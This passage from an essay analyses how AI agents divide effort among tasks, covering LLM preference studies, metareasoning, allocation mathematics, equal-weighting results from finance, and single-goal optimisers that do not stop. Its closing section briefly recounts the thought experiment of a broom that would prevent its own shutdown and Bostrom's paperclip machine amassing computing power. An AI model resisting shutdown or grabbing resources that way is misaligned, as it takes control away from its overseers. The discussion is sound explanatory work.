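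Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether a language model's apparent alignment with a culture is a stable property of the model or an artefact of how researchers ask, and found significant limitations in the survey methods used to measure it. They studied cultural alignment rather than utility fitting, but their warning about relying on one narrow style of question applies to both.

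A ranking also contains too little information, which is the more damaging problem for dividing effort. The construction from complete and transitive preferences fixes only the order of the outcomes, so utilities of 1 and 2 describe the same choices as utilities of 1 and 50, but the best division of effort can depend on the size of the gap. Under the invented response curves for the two tickets, with a budget of 200,000 tokens, the log message should get 50,000 tokens if it is 1.5 times as important as the migration, 100,000 if it is 5 times as important, and 150,000 if it is 50 times as important. An agent that knows only that the log message is more important cannot choose among these divisions.

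An agent's choices between gambles can supply the missing magnitudes. If an agent is indifferent between a guaranteed fix to the log message and a 1-in-50 chance of a sound migration (and otherwise nothing), it treats the migration as fifty times as important. Mazeika and colleagues tested preferences over gambles and found that larger models came closer to valuing each gamble at the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes.

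Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied models that estimate in numbers what a person wants, such as how much that person would pay for an item. If a model thinks someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also think that person would be indifferent between the first item and the second item plus $10. Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. The two findings are compatible, since a fit can improve with scale and still be poor. But an agent judging how much more a company cares about one ticket than another needs the kind of judgement that Ford and colleagues found unreliable.

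### From answers to effort

A model could have coherent and accurate preferences and still not put more effort into the tasks it considers more important. Choosing between two outcomes is a different skill from deciding whether to run another check. A model might learn to choose from human writing, which is full of opinions about what matters but seldom mentions how many times the author checked a result. If every task in later training earned one point, that training would not teach the model to match its effort to its preferences either.

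The choices in *AI Revealed Preferences* are closer to behaviour, because the models had to begin the task they picked. They favoured questions where, by each model's own labels, a good answer could help the asker a lot. The effect was about 204 Elo points, which means choosing such a question roughly three times in four over an otherwise similar one with little scope for help. This is the closest result in the study to a preference for important tasks. But the models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and that effect was larger, at 310 points. An answer can be both important and unwelcome, such as a report that the migration has already lost records. The experiment also measured only which task a model chose, not how hard it would have worked on the other one.

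*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the link between models' preferences and their performance. The researchers first measured how five models ranked 72 possible donation recipients. The models' advice to users about where to donate correlated with these rankings at 0.94 to 0.98. The researchers then gave the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a particular recipient.

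The models' performance hardly changed with who stood to gain. Two models were slightly more accurate when it was a favoured recipient, one tended the opposite way, and two showed no relationship. In the clearest case, accuracy was 88.9% for the least favoured recipients and 89.5% for the most favoured. On longer tasks with tools, no model showed a significant effect, although the researchers had too few runs to detect a small one.

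Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may push models to do well regardless of who benefits, and so outweigh their preferences. That would fit the three-premise argument. The models would have a ranking from their training data, but an objective that rewards every task alike would determine their effort. The researchers also suggest that the preferences may be shallow associations, too weak to affect much besides answers.

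Zhou and Ackerman set up an essay-writing competition in which models wrote no better for outcomes they preferred. Even with 1,000 lives at stake, the models wrote no better than when no prize was specified. Letting them reason before writing made no difference.

Urging the models directly did improve their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. But the passage that urged them both said the competition was important and, in effect, ordered them to try harder. A value-blind agent could obey that order without caring whether the competition was important.

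The objection from human text therefore refutes the idea that models have no ranking of their own. But it doesn't show that the ranking determines how much effort they make, and the evidence so far, from preferences over causes and donations, suggests that the ranking mostly doesn't.

### Whether work costs an agent anything

Premise 3 adds that nothing outside the objective makes up for its missing weights. People who are tired or short of time often ask whether a job is worth doing at all. *The peril of laziness lost* (2026), an essay by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, takes up the programmers' joke that laziness is a virtue. Programmers with limited time think carefully about simple designs because they don't want to spend future hours on clumsy ones. Cantrill argues that language models have no such incentive, because "Work costs nothing to an LLM", and that they will keep adding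 to a program without making it better.

The essay's main example is a newsletter site whose builder had boasted of producing 37,000 lines of code a day. Another engineer examined the site and found that a single page loaded several test harnesses, a text editor and eight versions of the same logo, one of them an empty file. This is one anecdote about a person who was proud of volume, and the agent may have been giving him what he wanted. Still, it illustrates the kind of work that someone short of time would probably have skipped.

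Taken literally, the premise is false, because somebody pays for the tokens. But Cantrill's argument only requires that the agent doesn't bear that cost, so that it never affects the agent's decisions.

Even that may be too strong. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues offered their models a shorter or a longer version of the same job, such as converting 10 temperatures or 20. Some jobs were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. At the same output length, models tended to choose the short version more often when the work was tedious, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. They behaved as though tedium counted against a job separately from the number of tokens it required.

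So these systems do have some aversion, but it is to tedious work. Checking migrated customer records one at a time is much more like alphabetical sorting than inventing metaphors. If the aversion carries over from choosing tasks to doing them, which the experiment didn't test, it would reduce effort on the checking that the company most needs.

### What one more step of thought is worth

Suppose, though, that an agent did feel the full cost of its work. The theory of rational metareasoning, which is about how a system should decide what to think about and for how long, makes it possible to say what would change. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the standard account in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treat a computation as an action like any other, with a value of its own:

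value of a computation = expected utility of the action chosen after it − expected utility of the best action available now − cost of the computation

An agent should keep thinking while this value is positive. A computation that can't change what the agent does has no benefit, so its value is negative whenever it uses any time or other resources. For the migration, another check is worthwhile only because it might lead the agent to submit a better script.

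The invented response curves show how this works. Say that the agent has already spent 50,000 tokens on each ticket, and that every further block of 50,000 costs $0.50. The benefit of a block is the increase in the chance of success multiplied by what success is worth to the company. Subtracting $0.50 gives its value:

| Next block of 50,000 tokens | Added chance of success | Log message worth $2, migration $100 | Both worth $10 | Log message worth $100, migration $2 |
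|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second block on the log message | 6 points | −$0.38 | +$0.10 | +$5.50 |
| Third block on the log message | 1 point | −$0.48 | −$0.40 | +$0.50 |
| Second block on the migration | 20 points | +$19.50 | +$1.50 | −$0.10 |
| Third block on the migration | 10 points | +$9.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.30 |

If the migration is worth $100 and the log message $2, the agent should stop work on the log message at once and put two more blocks into the migration. If the values are swapped, it should do the opposite. The chances of success and the price of tokens are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the dollar values. The formula takes these values as inputs and cannot calculate them. If the developer enters $10 for every ticket, it will return the best plan for a company that values every ticket at $10.

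If tokens are free, every entry in the table is positive, so the agent should spend all three blocks on each ticket, whatever the tickets are worth. This is an odd result for the three-premise argument, because it holds even for an agent with perfect weights. Free effort and separate limits for each task make the weights irrelevant to what the agent should do, but they don't explain why it would lack them. If the tickets share a limited budget, spending a block on one means giving up what it would have gained on the other, and the agent needs the utilities to work out that loss too.

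In practice, agents following this approach often evaluate one step at a time. In the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens, so any single early step appears to add nothing. An agent that looks only one step ahead would give up immediately. To keep going, it would have to estimate the value of the whole run.

### Length penalties

Someone might object that developers already penalise effort by subtracting from a model's reward for each token it uses. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata and colleagues (2024) based such a reward on the value of computation. The reward rises when a piece of reasoning makes the right answer more likely and falls with the reasoning's length. The trained models produced 20 to 37% fewer tokens with about the same performance.

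A penalty of this kind deducts points for effort but gives every task the same value. If a pass earns 1 point and each block of tokens deducts 0.05, a pass is worth twenty blocks, whether it saves the customer records or corrects a spelling. These are the proportions in the table's column where both tickets are worth $10. The agent will respond to how much another block helps and waste less effort on checks that change nothing, which is an improvement. But it would allocate its tokens the same way if the importance of the two tickets were swapped.

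Raising the penalty can make matters worse. At 0.15 per block, the agent skips the third block on the migration, because it adds only 0.10 to the expected reward. This saves $0.50 but lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, an expected loss of $10 if the company values the migration at $100. Similarly, a contractor who hates unnecessary work but doesn't know which ticket matters will cut corners on an important one about as readily as on an unimportant one.

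### What survives of the argument

Let *J*(*e*) be the score that an agent expects under its objective from a division of effort *e*. If swapping the importance of two tasks leaves *J*(*e*) the same for every possible division, then a division that was best before the swap is still best after it, and an agent that picks the best division has no reason to change it. This holds for any agent that actually maximises such an objective, however intelligent it is.

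The conditional doesn't cover agents for which importance affects the score indirectly. One example is the ticket-closing agent that the company suspends after a serious data loss, since important failures reduce the number of tickets it can close later. The conditional also doesn't settle ties. If the two tickets had identical response curves, giving the migration the larger share would yield as many expected passes as giving it the smaller one. An optimiser could then favour the migration without lowering its expected score. Preferences picked up from human writing might be most likely to affect effort in such cases.

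A language model trained on a flat count will not necessarily be value-blind either, because it may not maximise the count. The tastes that Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found are a reason to doubt that it does. Many optimisers are also not value-blind. An agent that maximises the weighted score of the two tickets optimises just as hard as one that maximises passes, and it moves 100,000 tokens from one ticket to the other when their importance is swapped.

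## When equal weights produce equal effort, and what equal effort costs

An ideal agent moves 100,000 tokens from one ticket to the other when the two swap importance, but that figure depends on the tickets' response curves and the budget. A general rule for dividing a budget shows when an agent that gives all tasks equal weight will also give them equal effort, and how much its principal loses when it does.

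Koopman (1953) studied this problem in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, asking how to divide a limited amount of effort between two related tasks. He had already worked on search problems for the US Navy, such as how to divide a search for a submarine or a downed pilot between two areas of sea (Engler, 1970, *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*).

### The equal-marginal-gain rule

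Suppose there are *n* tasks and a budget *B*. Task *i* has weight *wᵢ*, receives effort *eᵢ* and succeeds with probability *pᵢ*(*eᵢ*). The principal wants the largest possible value of

*w*₁*p*₁(*e*₁) + *w*₂*p*₂(*e*₂) + … + *wₙpₙ*(*eₙ*), where *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *eₙ* = *B*

Write *p*′(*e*) for the marginal gain at effort *e*. If the agent moves a small amount of effort from task 2 to task 1, each unit moved adds about *w*₁*p*₁′(*e*₁) to the total and removes about *w*₂*p*₂′(*e*₂). If the first number is larger, the agent should make the move. If the second is larger, it should move effort the other way. A division can therefore be the best one only if the two numbers are equal for every pair of tasks that receive effort:

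*wᵢpᵢ*′(*eᵢ*) = λ for every funded task, and *wᵢpᵢ*′(0) ≤ λ for every unfunded task

The number λ, which economists call the shadow price, is how much one more unit of budget would add to the total. A task left out of the objective has a weight of 0, so it gets nothing at any budget.

Effort often comes in whole units, such as complete attempts, and then the gains can't match exactly. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026), which covers dividing a model's attempts among questions, gives a condition for this case. All questions get the same first few attempts. Each attempt beyond those must gain at least λ, and one more attempt on any question must gain at most λ.

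These conditions guarantee the best division only if the response curves are concave, meaning that each unit of effort adds less than the one before. With concave curves, moving any more effort shifts it from where it added at least λ to where it adds at most λ.

If all the weights are equal, they cancel out, and the agent only has to equalise the marginal gains. If the response curves are also identical and strictly concave, each marginal gain occurs at just one level of effort, so equal marginal gains mean equal efforts and the agent splits its budget evenly. Equal weights don't guarantee an even split unless the curves meet both conditions.

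### Four tasks and sixteen units

Suppose a company has four tasks and 16 units of effort, and spending *e* units on any task gives it a chance of success *p* = 1 − exp(−*e*/4). Four units give a 63% chance of success, and eight give 86%. An agent that maximises the number of successes will give each task four units.

If the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 2, this even split scores 10.1. To find the best split, note that the marginal gain is exp(−*e*/4)/4. Setting *w* times this gain equal to λ, and writing *m* for 4λ, gives

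*eᵢ* = 4 ln(*wᵢ*/*m*)

The efforts add up to 16 when *m* is about 1.24. The tasks then get about 7.5, 4.7, 1.9 and 1.9 units, and the score rises to 11.1. On these curves, once a task gets any effort, doubling its importance adds a fixed 2.8 units, or 4 ln 2. It is therefore a coincidence that the most important task, which is four times as important as the least important ones, gets nearly four times the effort.

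With weights of 100, 10, 1 and 1, the agent should give 12.6 units to the first task, 3.4 to the second and none to the others. That scores 101.4, while the even split scores 70.8. The even split therefore loses 30% of the achievable score, compared with about 8% under the milder weights, so the loss from value-blindness grows as the spread of importance widens.

The last two tasks get nothing because their first unit would add value at a rate of 0.25, compared with 1.07 for the last unit on each funded task. The best split would give them something only if the budget exceeded about 28 units. Engler derives the same kind of cut-off for naval search, where the probability that the target is in a region replaces importance. If that probability is too low for the region's size, the searcher should skip the region.

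The loss also depends on how scarce effort is. With the same weights but only 4 units of effort, an even split scores 24.8 out of a possible 63.2. With 40 units, it scores 102.8 out of a possible 110.2, and with 80 the difference is less than 1. When the budget is large enough to finish nearly everything, a value-blind agent may do almost as well as one that allocates effort by importance.

### Logarithmic returns

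Some work improves gradually, with no point at which it succeeds or fails. For example, each doubling of the effort put into a manual might improve it by about the same amount. The value of such a task is *w* ln *e*, where ln is the natural logarithm, and its weighted marginal gain is *w*/*e*. Setting this equal to λ gives *e* = *w*/λ, so the best effort is proportional to importance. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 2 and a budget of 16, the best efforts are also 8, 4, 2 and 2.

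*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026) shows that this form follows from three assumptions: returns diminish, the values of separate tasks add up, and measuring effort in different units changes the total only by a constant.

The cost of an even split then has a simple formula. Let *W* be the total weight and *sᵢ* = *wᵢ*/*W* be each task's share of it. The best split gives task *i* an effort of *Bsᵢ*, and the even split gives it *B*/*n*. Subtracting the value of the second from that of the first gives

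loss = Σ *wᵢ* ln(*Bsᵢ*) − Σ *wᵢ* ln(*B*/*n*) = *W* × Σ *sᵢ* ln( *sᵢ* / (1/*n*) )

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weight shares from the uniform shares, written *D*(*s*‖*u*). In general,

*D*(*s*‖*t*) = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*tᵢ*)

measures how far one set of shares, *s*, is from another, *t*. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. Here *t* is the uniform set *u*, in which every share is 1/*n*.

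For weights of 8, 4, 2 and 2, the divergence *D* is 0.17, and for 100, 10, 1 and 1 it is 0.99. The divergence is easier to interpret when converted into extra budget. Multiplying the budget by *a* adds *W* ln *a* to the total value, so an agent that splits its budget evenly needs exp(*D*) times as much to match one that splits it optimally. It needs 19% more budget under the first set of weights and about 2.7 times as much under the second. With four tasks the factor never exceeds four, the limit when a single task has all the importance.

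With logarithmic returns, the loss doesn't shrink as the budget grows, because no task is ever finished. The logarithm is therefore a poor model of a chance of success, which can't rise above 100%. The logarithm also falls to minus infinity at zero effort, so every task always gets some effort. With weights of 100, 10, 1 and 1 and a budget of 16, the last two tasks get 0.14 units each, which might be too little to open the relevant file.

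### Equal weights with unequal effort

As the pass-maximising agent showed, tasks with equal weights should sometimes get different amounts of effort. Which task should get more depends on the budget. Suppose an agent has one easy task and one hard one, each with weight 1. The probability of success on each is *p* = 1 − exp(−*e*/*c*), where *e* is effort and *c* is 1 for the easy task and 10 for the hard one. The first unit of effort gives a 63% chance of success on the easy task but only 10% on the hard one.

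| Budget | Best effort, easy task | Best effort, hard task | Expected successes, best split | Expected successes, even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 5.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 1.45 | 1.39 |

With a budget of 2, the agent should ignore the hard task. At about 5.1, the best split happens to be even. With 10, the agent should give the hard task 70% of its effort, because the easy task is already about 95% certain to succeed. Someone who saw only the first or third row might conclude that the agent cared more about one task than the other.

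*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studies the same effect for repeated attempts by language models. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, after *k* attempts the next one adds *p*(1 − *p*)*ᵏ* to the chance of solving it. After three attempts, a fourth adds about 10.5 percentage points if *p* is 25%, 1 point if it is 1%, and 0.1 points if it is 90%. The best allocation therefore gives the most attempts to problems of intermediate difficulty and none to those that are hopeless at the current budget.

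A common alternative is to give harder problems more attempts. Bae surveyed 221 papers on allocating computation and found that at least 13 did this without reducing the number of attempts for hopeless problems. Bae then tested rules of this kind on stored attempts at mathematics and coding problems, and even gave the rules the true success rates.

The small model Pythia-1.4B solved competition mathematics problems in only 1.3% of attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, the ideal division would have solved 8.4 percentage points more problems than an even split. The best rule for giving harder problems more attempts did no better than the even split, and a rule that sorted problems into three tiers of difficulty did worse. On an easier set of school mathematics problems, which Llama-3-8B solved in 77% of attempts, the best rule achieved 93% of the possible improvement, though that was only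 1.9 points.

Every problem counted equally in these tests, so the 8.4 points are a cost of even effort that has nothing to do with importance.

Tasks that all have to succeed can still need quite different amounts of effort, because their response curves differ. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, consider a chain of agents in which one failure ruins the result, so the chain's reliability is the product of the agents' separate reliabilities. Under the best allocation, an extra token would add the same amount to the logarithm of each agent's reliability. In their example, five agents share 12,000 output tokens. Their formula gives about 4,200 tokens to the agent that benefits most slowly from extra tokens and about 1,300 to the one that benefits most quickly, whereas an even split gives each agent 2,400. If the agents' reasoning is always sound,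 using the formula instead of an even split raises the chance that the whole chain succeeds from about 61% to 74%.

### Tasks that need a minimum amount of effort

The argument so far has relied on concave curves. Suppose instead that each of the four tasks succeeds only if it gets at least 5 units of effort. An even split of 16 units gives each task 4, so every task fails. Giving three tasks 5 units each completes those three and leaves one unit over.

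Spending 4 units on each task satisfies the equal-marginal-gain condition, even though it is the worst possible division. Moving a small amount of effort between tasks changes nothing, so all the marginal gains are zero and therefore equal. An agent that tests only small changes to its plan would keep this division, but one that compares whole plans would find that it can finish three tasks.

An even split still completes nothing with a budget of 19, but with 20 it completes all four tasks and is the best division available. A principal who sees an agent fail at every task may therefore underestimate how close it was to finishing all of them.

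Some agent work needs a minimum amount of effort to succeed. For example, no model completed the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Four such attacks with 25 million tokens each would probably all fail, while one attack with all 100 million might succeed. But if the agent can make repeated independent attempts, each long enough to have some chance, the probability of success is concave in the number of attempts, even though it is not concave in the tokens spent within an attempt. Bae's model describes how to divide whole attempts between problems, not how to spend effort within an attempt.

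An agent that maximises completed tasks and understands the minimum effort each one needs will concentrate its effort. But if it counts all tasks equally and can complete only three of four, it has no reason to choose one set of three over another, so it may leave out the most important task. With weights of 100, 10, 1 and 1, leaving out one of the last two tasks gives a score of 111, while leaving out the first gives 12. A random choice averages 84.

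### When the weights are wrong

A serious argument for an even split is that a principal's estimates of importance may be bad enough to do more harm than good. The four tasks with the curve 1 − exp(−*e*/4) show how this can happen. In the table, each row is a set of true weights and each column is a way of dividing the 16 units.

| True weights | Even split | Best split for weights 8, 4, 2, 2 | Best split for weights 100, 10, 1, 1 | Halfway between even and the 100, 10, 1, 1 split |
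|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2, 2 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 11.0 |
| 100, 10, 1, 1 | 70.8 | 92.2 | 101.4 | 94.3 |

If the true weights are 8, 4, 2 and 2 but the company believes they are 100, 10, 1 and 1, it ranks the tasks correctly but still does slightly worse than if it had ignored importance. It exaggerates the differences and so abandons two tasks that deserved some effort. Underestimating the differences is much less harmful. If the true weights are 100, 10, 1 and 1, a company that makes this mistake still gets 92.2, far more than it would from an even split.

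Exaggerating the weights leads to larger losses when returns are logarithmic. An agent that divides effort by believed shares *t* when the true shares are *s* loses *W* × *D*(*s*‖*t*). Qian derives the same divergence for an agent that repeatedly bets its resources on a wrong model of the world. With true weights of 8, 4, 2 and 2, an even split loses 2.8, while a split based on the exaggerated weights loses 10.0.

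The best-known evidence for this defence comes from investment. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared methods for calculating the best portfolio with the "1/*N*" rule, which puts an equal share of the money into each of *N* assets. In their 2006 draft, titled *1/N*, they tested 14 such methods on seven sets of monthly returns, and none was consistently better than the equal split.

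The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, an investment's average return above the risk-free rate divided by how much that return varies. For a portfolio of US stock-market sectors, the standard optimising method had a ratio of 0.38 when judged on the same data it used to choose the portfolio. When judged on later returns, its ratio fell to 0.08. The equal split had a ratio of 0.19.

The optimising method does badly because it magnifies small errors. DeMiguel and colleagues give the example of two assets with the same expected return of 8%, the same volatility and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. But if an investor overestimates the first asset's return at 9%, the method puts 635% of the money into the first asset and −535% into the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first.

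Using parameters based on the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues found that the optimising method and its extensions would need around 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

These results are a warning about precise calculations from noisy estimates, but they apply only partly to tickets. An agent can't spend negative effort on a typo, and diminishing returns limit how much a small error in the weights can change the best division of effort. Importance can also be much easier to learn than the expected return on a share. The company might need only one sentence to tell the agent that the database is the only copy.

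DeMiguel and colleagues also say that optimising should beat equal weighting when data is plentiful, assets are few, and the best portfolio is much better than the equal one. The last condition clearly holds for the weights 100, 10, 1 and 1.

### Equal weights on reasons

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) is often taken as support for equal weighting in general. It covers predictions that combine several pieces of evidence, such as an applicant's test score, undergraduate grades and college. A "proper" linear model uses the weights that best fit past cases, and an "improper" one sets them some other way, such as by making them all equal.

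For psychology students at the University of Oregon, predictions made with equal weights correlated at 0.48 with the ratings their teachers later gave them. Weights fitted to half the students gave a correlation of 0.38 when applied to new ones, and the admissions committee's own judgements gave 0.19. Equal weights also predicted the grades of students in Illinois slightly better than fitted weights did (0.60 against 0.57). But fitted weights were better at distinguishing neurotic from psychotic patients (0.46 against 0.34), in a sample of 861 patients with 11 test scores each. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need as many as 15 or 20 cases for each piece of evidence before they do better than equal ones.

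Dawes weighted the pieces of evidence equally, not the applicants, so the method still ranks some applicants well above others. Applied to the two tickets, the same method would score each one on whether the damage can be undone, how many customers it affects and how long it might go unnoticed, and then add up the scores. The migration would come out far ahead of the typo. Dawes's results are a good reason to estimate importance with a simple formula, but they don't support an agent treating every ticket alike.

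The method also requires someone to know which way each piece of evidence points and to put the scores on a common scale before adding them. Dawes judged the predictions by correlation, which mostly reflects whether the ranking is right. The weights 8, 4, 2, 2 and 100, 10, 1, 1 have a correlation of 0.97, but an agent that divides its effort by the second set when the first is correct does worse than one that divides it evenly.

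### When nothing distinguishes the tasks

If an agent has no information about which task matters more, each task has the same expected weight. If the tasks also have identical concave curves, an agent maximising the expected total should split its effort evenly, even if it would respond perfectly to known weights. A single even split is therefore poor evidence of value-blindness.

An agent that prepares for the worst reaches the same answer if its tasks have identical curves. Suppose it knows only that the weights add up to *W*, and it assumes that all the importance may belong to the task least likely to succeed. Its guaranteed score is *W* times that task's chance of success. An even split maximises this score when the curves are identical, but when they differ, the agent has to equalise the chances of success instead. With the easy and hard tasks above and a budget of 11, it gives 1 unit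 to the easy task and 10 to the hard one, so complete ignorance of importance doesn't always favour equal effort.

Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, prove a related result for investors. Their investor has a best guess about how returns behave but prepares for the worst case within some distance of it. An error of a given size can do more harm when the portfolio is more concentrated, and it can do the least when the shares are equal. As the distance increases, limiting this harm matters more than following the best guess, and the best portfolio approaches equal shares of 1/*N*. Pflug and colleagues say they don't recommend equal shares in general.

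*Even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the result to charitable donations, provided the uncertainty is both high and similar for all the options. A company's uncertainty about its tickets seldom meets both conditions. It may have no idea which of two migrations matters more but be quite sure that both matter more than a typo. It then has a reason to treat the migrations alike, but not to give the typo an equal share.

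### Whether better information is worth its cost

An agent may also lack information about the response curves. Bae found that when an agent can check each answer but has no information that distinguishes the problems, the best policy is to attempt the unsolved ones in turn. Records of how a related model had done on the same problems helped, raising the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%.

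This advantage shrank as Bae made the records less accurate. It disappeared when their rank correlation with the true success rates fell to between about 0.3 and 0.55, depending on the method and the problems. Strong language models that judged difficulty from the text alone reached a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.40 for the weakest models, and their judgements brought little or no gain. These break-even points apply to estimates of difficulty, and for estimates of importance they would also depend on how widely importance varies.

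Gathering information also uses part of the budget. Bae (2026), in *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain*, studied programs that search for short routes through 100 cities by generating many routes and keeping the best. The first version reported no detectable benefit from uneven effort when the problems were alike. A later correction put the possible benefit at 1.1% to 1.6% and found that noise in the earlier method had inflated some estimates by about a percentage point.

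When half the maps had cities in clusters, which the programs had not seen in training, uneven effort improved the results of two of the three programs by about 12% to 14%. These figures exclude the effort spent finding out which maps needed more. In an exploratory test that counted 20 trial routes per map against the budget, the benefit fell to 3.4% for one program and 4.6% for the other.

### When the defence of even splits fails

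When tasks need a minimum amount of effort, an even split can be a poor choice even for an agent that knows nothing about their importance. Suppose the agent has 16 units of effort and four tasks that need 5 units each. An even split gives each task 4 units, so none is completed and the score is zero. If the agent instead picks three tasks at random and completes them, each task has a 75% chance of completion, so the expected score is 75% of the total weight, whatever the weights are.

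An agent that doubts its estimates of importance can respond to them less strongly and still do much better than one that ignores them. In the table of mistaken weights, a split halfway between the even and exaggerated ones scores 11.0 when the true weights are 8, 4, 2 and 2, which is better than either of the splits it combines. It scores 94.3 when the exaggerated weights are true. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) reports a similar result from finance, where a well-chosen combination of 1/*N* and a more sophisticated rule can beat both.

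The defence is weakest when the agent already has good information, for instance because the company has told it that the customer records exist nowhere else.

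## Why an optimiser with a single goal does not know when to stop

An agent with only one task doesn't need to compare tasks to divide its effort, but it must still decide how much effort to put in before it stops. If it maximises its chance of success and effort has no downside, it has no reason to stop until it is certain of success.

### The broom and the cauldron

Soares (2017), then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains the problem in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk at Google. His example comes from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water.

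Soares imagines Mickey writing a program for the broom that scores an outcome as 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program predicts the expected score of each available action and picks the action with the highest score it can find. Since the only scores are 1 and 0, the expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full.

Suppose the first few buckets raise this probability to 99.9%. A person would stop there. But the cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so another bucket would make success a little more likely, and the broom fetches it. Some doubt remains after that bucket too, so fetching another still gives a higher probability of success than stopping.

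The broom has a reason to keep working because the probability that the cauldron is full can always move closer to 1. This is true even though the objective looks modest, with a maximum score of 1 and no extra points for extra water. Soares adds that switching the broom off would make a full cauldron less likely, so a broom able to foresee this has a reason to prevent the shutdown.

Mickey cares about things that the program omits. Soares suggests scoring a flooded workshop at −10 and a death at −1,000,000, among many other terms. If the program included the flood, a bucket that raised the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% would add 0.0009 to the expected score. The broom should leave that bucket if it raised the chance of flooding by more than about 1 in 11,000.

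That would end the reckless pouring, but the broom could still measure the water level all night, because measuring doesn't flood anything. It will stop only if measuring has a downside, such as keeping it from another job that needs doing.

### Counting paperclips

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the same argument about a machine told to make a fixed number of paperclips. The number is ten in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. Once the machine appears to have made ten, becoming more certain of this always scores higher than stopping. It can recount them, and then look for faults in its own memory. Bostrom's machine goes on to build ever more computing equipment to increase its certainty.

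Only an extraordinarily capable machine could take things that far, but the recounting requires very little capability.

One member of the reading group proposed adding "and then do nothing" to the instruction. Each recount would then break the second half of the instruction, but the machine would have a reason to do all its checking before it finished the tenth paperclip. A deadline has a similar weakness. Once the deadline has passed, the machine can't change whether it met it, but it still has a reason to use every minute beforehand.

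### The value of a little more certainty

The customer-records migration shows how adding another goal changes the calculation. Suppose each extra check uses 50,000 tokens, which cost $0.50, and removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The table gives the value of each check to an agent that ignores this cost because its only goal is a sound migration, and to two agents that count it.

| Increase in certainty | Only goal, free effort | Migration worth $100 | Migration worth $1,000 |
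|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 99.9% | +0.009 | +$0.40 | +$8.50 |
| 99.9% to 99.99% | +0.0009 | −$0.41 | +$0.40 |
| 99.99% to 99.999% | +0.00009 | −$0.49 | −$0.41 |

Every number in the second column is positive, and would be in any further rows too. The gains shrink quickly, but the agent compares each one with zero, so it keeps checking. Multiplying the value of success by a million wouldn't change its choices. The other two agents stop, and the one with the more valuable migration makes one more check than the other.

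Opportunity cost limits effort in the same way as a price, because tokens spent on one task can't be spent on another. Suppose the agent has spent 50,000 tokens on the misspelt log message, and another 50,000 would raise its chance of success from 90% to 96%. Spending them on an extra check of the migration would raise the chance of success there from 99.9% to 99.99%. If the migration has a weight of 50 and the log message a weight of 1, the check is worth 0.045 and the work on the log message is worth 0.06. The agent should therefore work on the log message next, even though it considers the migration fifty times as important. After that, a further 50,000 tokens on the log message would add only 0.01, so the migration check becomes the better use of them.

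### Agents that keep doing pointless work

Current language models don't calculate like the broom, and they usually stop, partly because training has taught them what finished work looks like. But they can still repeat finished work. In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study agents that choose their own goals in a simulated household. They warn that without an external "done" signal, such agents can fall into loops, such as repeatedly cleaning a clean table. They give this as a reason for their design but don't measure how often it happens.

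AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) describes a less clear-cut case, from a week in December 2025 when the organisation let a group of language-model agents choose their own goals. Two agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, began cataloguing supposed faults in their computers. On the second day, one of the project's creators told them that most of these faults were their own input errors, and they stopped cataloguing them.

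Gemini 2.5 Pro also spent two and a half days trying to receive a single file. It tried email, shared links and several command-line tools, until another agent sent the file as 24 chat messages. A language model wrote this account, which carries a warning that it may contain errors.

The file really hadn't arrived, and each new attempt had some chance of working, so these agents weren't trying to remove a last trace of doubt. But two and a half days is a lot of effort for one file, and they don't seem to have treated anything else they could have done in that time as a reason to stop.

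### Stopping at "good enough"

An agent that *satisfices* stops looking once it finds an option that meets some standard. The term comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people do this instead of optimising. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* describes Simon's view as being that people settle for a good enough answer and then move on to the next problem. The broom filling the cauldron has only one goal, so it has no other problem to move on to.

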